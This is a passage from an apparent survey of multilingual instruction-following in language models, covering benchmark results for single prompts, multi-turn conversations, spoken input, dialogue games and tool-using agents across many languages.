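| XIFBench | 6 | 558 | Requirements met | 93.6 | 90.8 (Arabic and Swahili) |
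| MaXIFE | 23 | 795 | Average credit, including partial credit | 86.2 | 39.5 (Quechua) |

MaXIFE calls its partial-credit score "loose", which has nothing to do with loose checking in IFEval.

GPT-4o scored slightly higher in Spanish (89.8) than in English on M-IFEval, but the prompts are not translations of each other, and 87% of the Spanish prompts had only one constraint, compared with 56% of the English ones. GPT-4o also scored higher in Swedish than in English on MaXIFE, which Liu and colleagues could not explain.

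Marco-Bench-MIF is the best of these tests for comparing many languages, but its per-language scores don't fully match the paper's summary. Zeng and colleagues write that even Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaches only 50% to 60% in low-resource languages such as Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh. In their per-language results, Claude scored 62.3 in Yoruba, 80.2 in Nepali and 75.6 in Kazakh, against 90.3 in English. It also scored lower in Polish (74.5) than in Swahili (81.3), as did GPT-4o. Polish has far more training text than Swahili, so the Polish prompts or checks may be faulty.

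Open models had much larger gaps. On XIFBench, Qwen 2.5 72B met 90.5% of requirements in English and 40.9% in Swahili, and the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 87.8% to 10.0%. On CL-IFEval, six open models scored between 56% and 88% in English and between 12% and 23% in Yoruba.

### Newer models

Commercial models from the second half of 2025 still showed a gap, though a smaller one. Jayakumar and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on 321 prompts that native speakers had approved in all 14 languages. The table gives loose prompt-level accuracy in percent.

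| Model | English | Hindi | Sanskrit | Average of the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9 | 88.8 | 70.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 85.0 | 64.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 53.6 | 32.4 | 38.2 |

With 321 prompts, a difference of two or three points may be due to chance. GPT-5's six-point gap between English and the average is probably real, since it scored lower than in English in all 14 languages. Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their scores by roughly five to eight points, though the smallest model's gap with English barely narrowed.

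The researchers built a second set of prompts from text written in each language, to make the constraints more natural. Oddly, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 62.6% on this set, slightly below Llama 3.1 8B at 64.1%, although Llama failed most of the translated prompts. The second set therefore doesn't mainly measure command of the language.

*CAPITU* uses Portuguese prompts that Bonás and colleagues wrote from scratch around eight classic Brazilian novels. GPT-5.2 obeyed every constraint in 98.5% of the 200 single-turn prompts when it reasoned first, and in 91.5% when it didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 73.5% under strict checking and 84.0% under loose checking, which ignores extra lines and formatting, so those accounted for about ten points of its shortfall. These scores show that a strong model can obey constraints in Portuguese almost perfectly, but *CAPITU* has no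 English version, so they don't show whether it does so as well as in English.

### Which constraints fail most

Exact counts are the hardest constraints to obey. The 18 models tested in *CAPITU* hit an exact word count only 21.1% of the time on average, a difficulty that is probably not specific to Portuguese. They obeyed bans, such as a forbidden word, 99.1% of the time. Jayakumar and colleagues found the same contrast with keywords: models were good at leaving a word out but had trouble including it, especially a set number of times. Including a word is harder because the model must produce exactly the right form, whereas it can avoid a word by choosing any of many others.

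Bans on letters or scripts are different, because the language may offer no easy alternative. Dussolle and colleagues asked for Japanese text without katakana, the script Japanese writers normally use for borrowed words such as "computer". Only eight of 56 replies (14.3%) complied. In French, GPT-4o had to name the hormone that declines in menopause without using the letter œ. It answered *œstrogène*, which is correct but contains the banned letter. The Canadian spelling *estrogène* would have been correct without it.

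None of the eight models used the Spanish letter ñ the required number of times, though only four prompts tested this. One prompt asked for nine words with ñ, and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave two. Dussolle and colleagues contrast this with high English scores on instructions such as using the letter *c* at least 60 times. But that task is easier, because *c* is common and the count has no upper limit. The ñ failures may have more to do with how models process text than with their Spanish, because models receive tokens rather than individual letters. The same models always used Spanish question marks correctly, and they added the right accents to French text 98.2% of the time.

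XIFBench and MaXIFE seem to disagree about style. In lower-resource languages, XIFBench found the largest declines on style and situation constraints, and smaller ones on format and numerical limits. On MaXIFE, models did well on style and tone in all languages and had more trouble with punctuation and exact repetition. The results differ partly because the studies tested different models. Qwen 2.5 72B and GLM-4 9B declined on XIFBench, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash showed almost no decline. MaXIFE tested only commercial models. XIFBench also left out many of the language-specific constraints that are hardest for models.

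### Whether the gap grows with more constraints

At the prompt level, the gap would grow even if extra constraints caused no extra difficulty. Suppose a model obeys each constraint 95% of the time in English and 85% of the time in another language, and that its failures are independent. The chance of obeying *n* constraints at once is then 0.95ⁿ in English and 0.85ⁿ in the other language:

| Constraints | English | Other language | Gap |
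|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| 3 | 86% | 61% | 24 points |
| 5 | 77% | 44% | 33 points |

On XIFBench, GPT-4o met 93.6% of individual requirements in English and 90.8% in Swahili, a gap of under three points. It met *all* the requirements of an instruction 76.9% of the time in English and 65.6% in Swahili, a gap of 11 points. Instructions had 4.7 requirements on average. If failures were independent, the smaller gap would compound to about ten points over that many requirements, so compounding accounts for most of the larger gap.

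The larger gap is still the one that matters to the user, because a note that breaks one of five constraints may be useless. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell somewhat more steeply in medium- and low-resource languages as they added constraints. The decline was modest for Gemini 2.0 Flash and severe for Qwen and GLM in Swahili.

*CAPITU* shows that models differ in how much their compliance drops as constraints are added. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed 85.7% of prompts with one constraint but 46.7% of those with three or four, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning fell only from 100% to 96.7%. Some of the decline occurs because prompts with more constraints also contain harder ones, such as exact word counts.

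### Misunderstanding the instruction or failing to carry it out

If a user asks in Swahili for a formal letter and gets a casual one, the model may have misunderstood the request, or it may not know how to write formal Swahili. Or the grader may have judged the Swahili letter by a different standard.

XIFBench is designed to rule out this third explanation. GPT-4o broke each English instruction down into yes-or-no questions, such as whether each section has at most two sentences. The questions are in English and are the same for all six languages. To grade a Swahili reply, GPT-4o answers them using the reply and both the Swahili and English versions of the instruction. The researchers also translated the instructions back into English and found that only 0.29% of requirements had changed. Human annotators agreed with 95.8% of GPT-4o's verdicts in English and 92.3% in Swahili.

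This makes it unlikely that lost or altered requirements explain the large gaps. But we can't tell from a grader's "no" whether the model misread the instruction or couldn't carry it out. If a model keeps to a numerical limit in Hindi but gets the style wrong, it must have understood at least the limit, so its Hindi writing may be the problem. This evidence is weak because a style request may also be harder to understand than a number.

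Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the questions and constraints in English instead of the target language, but still required replies in the target language. Its score rose from 31.5% to 52.7% in low-resource languages and stayed at about 68% in high-resource ones. English instructions closed more than half of the 36-point gap between the two groups, which suggests that much of the trouble was understanding the instructions. The remaining 16 points may reflect difficulty with writing. However, a reply that slipped into English could still pass a check on length or emoji, which would inflate the improvement. The researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash for the full experiment because small trials had shown better results with them than with stronger models.

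Jayakumar and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the prompt is in an Indic language and the reply must be in English, for example entirely in capitals. The Llama and Aya families scored over 50 points lower than with English prompts, which suggests that writing in Indic languages is not the only problem. Even in Hindi, the average gap was 28 points, compared with 11 to 16 for other types of constraint. Some replies showed language confusion, staying in the language of the prompt. Others were in English but ignored the instruction about capitals, even though the same models could follow it when it was given in English.

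The Gemma family lost only eight points on these prompts, but when English prompts required a reply in another language, it often added translations or transliterations in brackets. These broke the rule that the entire reply be in the requested language, though the model had apparently understood the request and could write the language.

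## Sustaining a conversation over several turns

The İzmir student's second message asks for the same note in English for her flatmate. The model has to work out which note she means, and it should probably keep to the 30-word limit from her first message. A test with a single reply can't show whether it does this. Researchers use three kinds of test that can, which differ mainly in who decides what the user says next.

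In a **scripted test**, researchers write all the user's messages in advance. Every model gets the same messages, which makes scores easy to compare, but the script can't react to a reply. If a model misreads the first message, a real user would correct it, while the script continues regardless. Some scripted tests also supply the assistant's earlier replies, so that the model writes only the last one. These tests show whether the model can use the history of a conversation, but not whether it could have sustained the conversation up to that point itself. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues) adds that tests with a fixed number of turns soon become too easy and ignore the user's experience. In its framework, a program that imitates a user keeps sending requests until its simulated patience runs out.

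In a **contingent test**, such as a guessing game, each message depends on what the model has just said. The model must use its partner's replies to succeed, and fixed rules determine whether it has. But games are narrow and have strict formats, so a model can lose for reasons that wouldn't matter in an ordinary chat.

In **free chat**, people talk to models about whatever they like and vote for the replies they prefer, as on the website LM Arena. This is the closest of the three to normal use. But Hakimov and colleagues point out that researchers can't control what it tests or repeat it. Comparing languages is also difficult because Turkish users may make different requests from English users and may vote more strictly or leniently.

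### Multi-IF and the fall in accuracy by turn

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns IFEval's English prompts into scripted conversations of three turns, with the original prompt as the first turn. For each of the other two, the researchers picked a type of constraint at random and had Llama 3.1 405B phrase it as a user's message. A user might first ask for an advertisement without commas, then ask for it in capitals, and then ask for it in under 100 words. Each reply must obey every constraint so far. Llama also translated the conversations into French, Russian, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Chinese, and annotators checked the translations and rewrote 15% of them. The final dataset has 4,501 conversations in eight languages, including English.

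The user's messages are fixed, but the model sees its own earlier replies. Its score for each turn averages four figures: strict and loose accuracy on single constraints, and strict and loose accuracy on whole conversations, which count as failures if the model breaks any constraint. All 14 models, which date from 2024 or earlier, got worse with each turn. The table gives scores in percent for two of them.

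| Language | GPT-4o, turn 1 | GPT-4o, turn 3 | o1-preview, turn 1 | o1-preview, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.4 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 77.3 |
| Spanish | 87.6 | 64.5 | 91.2 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 80.5 | 63.1 | 85.8 | 70.3 |
| Hindi | 81.2 | 62.1 | 87.1 | 70.9 |
| Russian | 78.9 | 50.1 | 83.5 | 53.1 |
| Average of all eight | 84.3 | 63.1 | 87.7 | 70.7 |

As with single prompts, some of this decline is arithmetic, because a reply at turn 3 has more constraints to obey than one at turn 1. To separate out forgetting, He and colleagues calculated

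forgetting ratio = constraints obeyed at one turn but broken at the next ÷ constraints obeyed at the first of these turns.

If a model obeys 100 constraints at turn 1 and breaks 15 of them at turn 2, its forgetting ratio is 15%. Stronger models had lower ratios, and most models had higher ratios between turns 1 and 2 than between turns 2 and 3. The name is slightly misleading, because a model that has to rewrite its text can make new mistakes without forgetting anything. A model that obeys a rule nine times in ten would have a ratio of about 10% even with a perfect memory. o1-preview and o1-mini, the only two models that reasoned before answering, went on to obey about 25% of the constraints they had broken, a higher share than the other models.

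He et al. conclude that error rates are generally higher in languages with non-Latin scripts. This was true of GPT-4o at turn 1, but by turn 3 it scored only 1.4 points lower in Chinese and 2.4 points lower in Hindi than in Spanish. Some other models had more trouble with Hindi. Mistral Large 2, for example, scored 43.9% in Hindi and 57.6% in Spanish at turn 3.

Russian was the lowest-scoring language at turn 3 for 11 of the 14 models. He and colleagues suggest that the models had too little Russian training data, but that seems unlikely, since Russian has more public web text than any language except English. Errors in Russian were especially common for rules about how a reply must start or end, so problems with the prompts or the checking programs may partly explain the low scores. The English set also contains constraints that the researchers didn't translate into every language, such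 as the one about capitals. This may be why o1-preview scored lower in English at turn 1 than in six other languages.

Newer models do better, at least in Portuguese. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) gives strict accuracy on the Portuguese part of Multi-IF, averaged over the three turns. On high reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 87.2%. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 83.7%. In the 2024 results for Portuguese, GPT-4o averaged about 75% over the three turns and o1-preview about 81%, but those scores include loose accuracy, so the comparison is rough. The averages also don't show whether accuracy still falls between the first turn and the third. Across all eight languages, the best developer-reported score on LLM Stats' *Multi-IF* page as of June 2026 was 80.6%, for a Qwen3 reasoning model, but the page doesn't include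 the newest commercial models.

### Longer conversations

Other studies, mostly in English, also find that performance declines over turns. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes MT-Eval, a 2024 benchmark on which errors compounded from one turn to the next and models did worse the further back the relevant information was. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which performance on six writing and coding tasks fell by an average of 39% when users revealed the details bit by bit. Models tended to answer too early and then rely on their own mistaken answers.

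Models also do worse over several turns on medical questions. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presented the possible answers to clinical questions over several turns instead of all at once. Across 17 models, accuracy and the ability to resist wrong suggestions fell by up to 30% on average. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average grade fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. The follow-up questions may be harder, but the grade of GPT-4o, a weaker model, fell only half as much, so difficulty may not fully explain the drop.

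*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) uses the longest conversations and tests whether a model sticks to what the dialogue has established, such as a persona. In a trial with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4 still did so in 92.5% at turn 20 and 82.5% at turn 50, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 47.5% to 32.5%. In most of the late failures, the model could apparently recall the earlier information but no longer acted on it.

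It is much less clear whether the decline is steeper in other languages. In the same study's pilot, which used 30 scenarios and three models, retention was 3 to 7 points lower in Chinese than in English and another 3 to 4 points lower in Japanese. These differences are barely measurable, since one scenario out of 30 is worth 3.3 points for a single model. Japanese did worst on keeping a persona, scoring 8.9 points below English, which the researchers attribute to Japanese politeness norms competing with the assigned persona.

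MultiChallenge, a scripted English test of memory and consistency over several turns, gives mixed results in translation. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) ran six models on it in English and Russian. Russian scores ranged from 5 points below English, for T-Pro 2.0, to 2.6 points above, for Qwen3-235B. The translation company LILT translated a similar set of English conversations into Arabic, German and Korean, and found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all scored below their English scores of 51% to 54%. LILT sells multilingual data, so it has an interest in finding a gap.

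The selection of MultiChallenge conversations may also hide part of any gap between English and other languages. Scale Labs, which built the test, kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models failed in English. Some of these failures may have come from details of the English wording that disappear in translation. This selection lowers English scores more than scores in other languages, although the effect should be weaker for models that weren't among the six.

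### Conversations as games

Hakimov and colleagues provide the broadest test in which each turn depends on earlier ones. In August 2026 they published results for nine models playing 14 dialogue games in 30 languages: the 24 official languages of the EU plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Each model played 400 episodes per language, or 380 in Chinese, where five-letter Wordle doesn't work, for a total of about 108,000 episodes. The games include negotiating over a set of items, finding an object through yes-or-no questions, describing a picture and exploring a map.

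Taboo is one of the simplest. A Turkish episode might go like this:

1. One copy of the model receives a target word, such as *kitap* ("book"), and three related words that it must not use, such as *sayfa* ("page"), *yazar* ("author") and *kütüphane* ("library").
2. It writes a clue. A program called the game master checks that the clue has the required form and contains no forbidden word.
3. A second copy of the model, which sees the clue but not the target, guesses *defter* ("notebook").
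4. The first copy learns of the wrong guess and writes another clue, which now has to separate a book from a notebook.
5. The episode ends when the second copy guesses the word or runs out of attempts.

A script couldn't include step 4, because nobody knows in advance what the wrong guess will be. If a player's message doesn't have the required form, the game master aborts the episode.

The overall score, called clemscore, combines reliability and skill:

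clemscore = percentage of episodes played to the end × average quality of those episodes ÷ 100

A model's score is the percentage of episodes it plays to the end, multiplied by the quality of its play in those episodes and divided by 100. Quality runs from 0 to 100, and both the percentage and the quality are averages over the 14 games. In Maltese, GPT-5.4 finished 99.8% of its episodes with a quality of 92.2, so its score is 99.8 × 92.2 ÷ 100 = 92.0. In Irish, GLM-5.2 finished 76.4% with a quality of 53.0, which gives 40.5. In English, it finished 88.4% with a quality of 74.3. GLM-5.2 therefore broke the format more often in Irish than in English, but the drop in quality in the episodes it finished was larger.

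| Model | Average of 30 languages | English | Turkish | Maltese | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.8 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.6 | 65.6 | 63.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.5 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 64.3 | 37.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 40.5 | 54.6 | 33.2 | 12.3 | 19.3 |

The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, beat all seven models with downloadable weights in every official EU language. Among those languages, each of the seven scored lowest in Irish or Maltese. Being developed in a country that speaks the language helped a model only a little. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 71.3 in Chinese, its best language, while GPT-5.4 scored 91.3.

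### What the game scores hide

The study's most striking result is that GPT-5.4 had equal average scores in Maltese and English, but its scores differed within individual games. It did worse in Maltese in two of the games that depend most on vocabulary, scoring 82 against 95 in Taboo and 71 against 86 in Codenames, where a player must find one clue that links several words. It made up the difference mainly in a game about the layout of a map (85 in Maltese against 65 in English) and in Wordle (74 against 64). Each of these results comes from 20 to 35 episodes, so any one of them could be due to chance. Still, the equal averages are better evidence that GPT-5.4 can cooperate in Maltese than that its Maltese vocabulary is as good as its English.

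The evidence for GLM-5.2's drop in Irish is stronger. It scored lower in Irish than in English in 12 of the 14 games, including Taboo (30 against 92) and negotiation (16 against 60), so a fault in one game couldn't explain the drop.

Some other low scores probably do come from a single fault. In Clean Up, where two players sort objects into the right places, GPT-5.4 scored 99 or 100 in 28 languages but 5 in both Spanish and Portuguese. None of the other eight models scored above 3 in either language. Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge that a few combinations of game and language have near-zero results because of parsing, the step in which a program reads the model's answer. Clean Up is also why GPT-5.4's quality score was eight points lower in Spanish than in English. Without this game, the model averages about 91 in both languages, so the gap is not evidence that its Spanish is weaker.

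GPT-5.4's low score in Romanian, its weakest language at 74.1, has a similar explanation. The model scored 13 or less in three games and averaged 94 in the other 11. One of the three was the Reference Game, in which a player describes an object so that a partner can pick it out. GPT-5.4 scored 13 there, while Apertus, by far the weakest model overall, scored 100. Apertus is unlikely to have better Romanian, so GPT-5.4 probably gave its answers in a form that the program didn't accept.

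These faults could come from how the researchers produced the games. GPT-5.2 translated the prompts and parsing rules, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked them. Native speakers then checked six of the languages: German, Russian, Chinese, Turkish, Greek and Hungarian. Using models from two developers should catch some errors, but the two top-scoring models come from the same developers, and the wording may have been slightly easier for them to follow. But at least one model finished 86% or more of its episodes in every language, so the games were generally playable. Serbian and Croatian, which are very similar, also got similar average scores, 55.8 and 56.9.

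The study ran each language only once. It also has no human scores, so it can't show whether 92 would be a good score for a Maltese speaker, or whether the Maltese word lists are harder than the English ones.

Self-play is a more basic limit, because both players are copies of the same model and share its habits. If GPT-5.4 writes a clue in strange Maltese, its copy may understand it, while a Maltese speaker would be puzzled. A human partner would also change the subject, make spelling mistakes and forget the rules. The games therefore show only that a model can keep track of a goal in Maltese and adjust to what its partner says when that partner is a copy of itself.

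### Whether people agree with the tests

Free chat is a useful check because a model can be good at games and still be unpleasant to talk to. Hakimov and colleagues compared their English ranking of five models with LM Arena's and got a Kendall's tau of 0.60. Five models make ten pairs, and the two rankings agreed on the order of eight pairs and disagreed on two, so tau is (8 − 2) ÷ 10. Five models are too few for firm conclusions, but Nemotron 3 Ultra stands out because it came third in the English games and only 91st on LM Arena.

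Something similar happens in Portuguese. Laitz and colleagues also used BRACEval, a set of 150 scripted multi-turn conversations, some about Brazilian culture and some testing whether the model gives in when a user challenges it. A model's score is how often its replies beat GPT-4o's. Sabiazinho-4, a small Brazilian model, scored 66.0% and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 60.2%, although GPT-5.2 was six points ahead on the Portuguese part of Multi-IF. Obeying every rule over three turns and giving the better reply are different skills, and a developer could easily improve one without the other.

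### When the conversation is spoken

All of these tests use typed text, but many people talk to chat models aloud. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) gives models the same 354 conversations with the user's messages either as audio or as a transcript that keeps the hesitations and corrections. It covers ten languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish, French, Russian, German, Italian, Thai and Vietnamese. A speaker might order five sticks of butter, change it to ten, and then go back to five, and the model must act on the final number. Other conversations test whether the model remembers information, keeps following an earlier instruction, or stays consistent.

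Each conversation in this test has a fixed, scripted history, with the assistant's earlier replies given as text. The model writes only one reply, and OpenAI's o4-mini grades it against a list of about four requirements. The conversation counts as a success only if the reply meets them all. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over the ten languages, for four of the six main models. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced part of the audio with the model's own transcript of it.

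| Model | Transcript | Audio | Audio, but earlier messages as text | Audio, but latest message as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 50.8 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 | 38.6 |

Meta's Muse-Spark scored best of the six models with transcripts and worst with audio, so a model's text score can be a very poor guide to how well it handles spoken conversation. Qwen3.8 scored almost as well with audio as with transcripts, which shows that the drop is avoidable.

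A model can also perform similarly across languages in text but not in speech. Given transcripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 63.0% of conversations in English, 65.5% in Chinese, and between 60% and 65% in each of the other eight languages. Given audio, it succeeded in 60.2% in English but only 50.8% in Chinese. Synthetic speech in general is unlikely to be the cause. The English audio is of real people and the audio in the other nine languages is synthesised, but when the researchers synthesised the English too, Gemini's score changed by just 0.6 points. The Chinese synthesis could still be worse than the English.

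Similar average scores in text and speech can hide losses. Qwen3.8 failed in speech on about 12% of the memory requirements it had met from transcripts, but it made up for most of these losses by meeting others it had missed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts, but Muse-Spark's losses were too large for that explanation. In speech, it followed 57% of the earlier instructions that it had followed correctly in text, and only 40% in Japanese.

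For the two models that lost the most, the earlier messages caused more of the loss than the latest one. Replacing the earlier audio with text raised Muse-Spark's score by 20 points, compared with 6 for the latest message, and the earlier messages mattered more in all ten languages. This is partly because there are several earlier messages, so replacing them removes more audio. However, the text came from the model's own transcription, so Muse-Spark could transcribe much of what the user had said but couldn't use it as well as audio. A voice app built on such a model could avoid much of the loss by transcribing each message and keeping the text, though this would require some extra processing.

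## Completing tasks for a user through conversation

A chat model can converse fluently in Turkish and still fail to do what the user asked. To cancel an order or book a flight, it needs tools, which are functions that a program runs for the model, such as one that looks up an order. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task. Tools commonly require values in English even when the user writes in another language, so an agent often has to work in two languages at once.

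### One task from request to report

Suppose the student in İzmir ordered a heater online when her boiler broke down, and the landlord has now repaired the boiler. She writes to the shop's agent, whose tools, records and rules are in English. The agent has to do five things:

1. Understand the request. She writes *Geçen hafta sipariş ettiğim ısıtıcıyı iptal etmek istiyorum, artık ihtiyacım yok* ("I want to cancel the heater I ordered last week; I no longer need it").
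2. Find the order. A tool returns English records for a "space heater" and a "heated blanket", and the agent has to match *ısıtıcı* to the first.
3. Follow the policy. The shop cancels only orders that haven't shipped, and only after the customer confirms, so the agent must ask her in Turkish and wait for the answer.
4. Cancel the order. The tool requires a reason from a fixed list, such as "no longer needed". If the agent enters *artık ihtiyacım yok*, the tool rejects it, although the meaning is right.
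5. Report back, in Turkish, that the order is cancelled and when the refund will arrive.

In most tests of this kind, another language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the shop's database ends up in the expected state, here with the heater cancelled and nothing else changed. The quality of the agent's Turkish doesn't affect this score, so researchers have to measure it separately.

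### BabelArena

*BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 699 tasks in each of 23 languages. The tasks come from four existing benchmarks: VitaBench (ordering food and booking travel), DeepPlanning (planning trips and shopping), τ³-Bench (customer service under a company's policy) and Claw-Eval (office and research tasks). Gemini 3.5 Flash played the user, and each model attempted each task three times.

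The table gives two percentages for each group of languages. "Success" is the share of attempts in which the agent completed the task. "Consistent" is the share in which everything the agent showed the user was in the user's language, according to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The high-resource group has seven languages, including English, Chinese and Spanish. The medium group has eight, including Turkish and Hindi, and the low group has eight, including Tamil, Kazakh and Burmese.

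| Model | Success, high | Success, medium | Success, low | Consistent, high | Consistent, medium | Consistent, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 90.4 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 94.5 | 84.5 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 98.6 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 43.9 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 90.9 | 89.6 |

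Success rates were 5.7 to 9.5 points lower in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. The gap between English and the low-resource languages may be larger, since English is only one of the seven languages in the high-resource group. Claude's and Qwen 3.8's scores are too close to rank the two models. Qwen's results are also slightly inconsistent. Its scores average 49.2% across the four benchmarks but 47.8% across the 23 languages.

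Completing tasks and staying in the user's language are different skills. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed in the user's language most consistently in every group, but its task completion rate in the low group was eight points lower than Claude's.

The consistency measure is strict, because one English sentence makes a whole attempt inconsistent. Kuang and colleagues examined 2,000 inconsistent attempts from DeepPlanning and Claw-Eval and found that 91.2% of the switches were to English. On Claw-Eval, these were mostly short announcements before a tool call, such as "Let me check the weather now". On DeepPlanning, where consistency was lowest, 13 of 20 replies the researchers read had an English sentence just before the plan. A user who reads no English could probably still use most of these plans, so the scores overstate the problem.

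### Measuring reliability

The student needs her order cancelled the first time she asks, so it matters how consistently an agent succeeds. Pass^k is the share of tasks that a model solves in all of *k* independent attempts. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, as in the table above, and Pass^3 is the share of tasks solved in all three attempts. The much more lenient pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds.

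For example, suppose an agent attempts three tasks three times each, and solves one task three times, another twice and the third never. It succeeded in five of nine attempts, so Pass^1 is 56%. It solved only one of the three tasks every time, so Pass^3 is 33%. It solved two of them at least once, so pass@3 is 67%.

In the low-resource group, Claude Opus 4.8 had a Pass^1 of 44.8%. If it were equally likely to solve every task, its Pass^3 would be 0.448 × 0.448 × 0.448, or about 9%. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its Pass^3 would equal its Pass^1. The actual Pass^3 was 29.6%, so Claude's failures cluster in certain tasks. Differences in difficulty between the four benchmarks don't fully explain this, because the same calculation done separately for each benchmark, over all 23 languages, gives an average Pass^3 of about 13%, compared with an actual average of 32%.

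The clustering is partly good news because it means Claude can do many tasks dependably in these languages. But the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes repeated attempts more alike, so Pass^3 may be lower in ordinary use.

Agents completed fewer tasks in lower-resource languages, but they were about as consistent from one attempt to the next. Dividing Pass^3 by Pass^1 measures this consistency separately from how many tasks an agent can do. The ratio changed by no more than 0.02 between language groups for any of the five models. For Claude, it was 0.67 in the high-resource group and 0.66 in the low-resource group.

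### Loops, searches and cost

Kuang and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash label the main error in 1,600 failed VitaBench attempts, 400 each in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. A wrong or incomplete result was the most common error in every language. Thai and Tamil had larger shares of tool errors and of loops, in which the agent repeats a step without making progress. Errors that were explicitly about language made up only 3% to 5% of each model's failures. They were most common in Tamil, where agents often passed a tool an input value in the wrong language.

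That small percentage probably understates the effect of language, since a loop can also start with a language problem. For example, in DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, the agent searches a catalogue in the user's language, and the search looks for products that share words with the query. Qwen 3.8 Max made 5.4 searches per attempt in English and 21.9 in lower-resource languages, and the share that found nothing rose from 7% to 67%.

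In one Telugu task, Qwen first searched in English and found nothing. It eventually switched to Telugu and bought the same four products as in the English version. Both runs count as successes, though the Telugu run took 201 tool calls, compared with 25 for the English one.

On VitaBench, tasks in lower-resource languages also used 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens as the same tasks in English, but only 0.97 to 1.16 times as many turns. Most of the increase therefore comes from needing more tokens for the same content, rather than from longer conversations.

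### Arguments in the wrong language

The agent in the Telugu task used English where the catalogue needed Telugu. *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics conference, 2026) examines the opposite mistake, as in step 4 of the heater example. The study gave 13 models single requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, with tools that accepted only English values. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied the user's own words into the arguments.

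The researchers then translated everything except the values the tool needed. These errors became much rarer, and some models, including GPT-5, did about as well as in English or better. This is good evidence that understanding Chinese or Hindi wasn't the main problem. In Igbo, the models seldom copied the user's words, and misunderstandings caused more of the failures.

Luo and colleagues tried three simple remedies: telling the model to use English values, translating the request into English first, and translating the arguments afterwards. For Chinese and Hindi, all three reduced the number of arguments in the wrong language, but none matched English performance. For Igbo, they helped little and sometimes made things worse.

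Part of the remaining gap may come from the scoring, which requires the exact expected wording. The researchers accepted "a large bed" as a translation of "queen-size bed", but marked the model wrong unless it produced "queen-size bed". Even in English, paraphrasing the requests caused many more errors. Training may work better than these remedies. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples removes a large fraction of the errors in which the model calls the right tool but gives it an argument in the wrong language.

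### Translating one part at a time

A business might translate only its conversations with customers, or its entire system. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) tested these cases separately in *SEATauBench*. They adapted retail, airline and telecom service tasks into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino, and ran them with GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5.

| What the agent sees in the other language | Average success per attempt |
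|---|---|
| Nothing (all in English) | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| Tool descriptions | 55% |
| The conversation, tools, policy and database | 51% |

The 55% is misleading because it covers only two models. It apparently leaves out Kimi, the strongest, which did at least as well on average with translated tool descriptions as with English ones. The other two averaged about 56% in English, so translating the tool descriptions alone probably made little difference. The large drop came when everything was translated, with success rates ranging from 45% in Thai to 58% in Chinese.

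Keeping a shop's internal systems in English may therefore reduce the number of completed tasks only slightly, but the agent may use the wrong language more often. Agents used the expected language in 75% to 82% of their turns when only the conversation was translated, compared with 92% to 98% when everything was translated.

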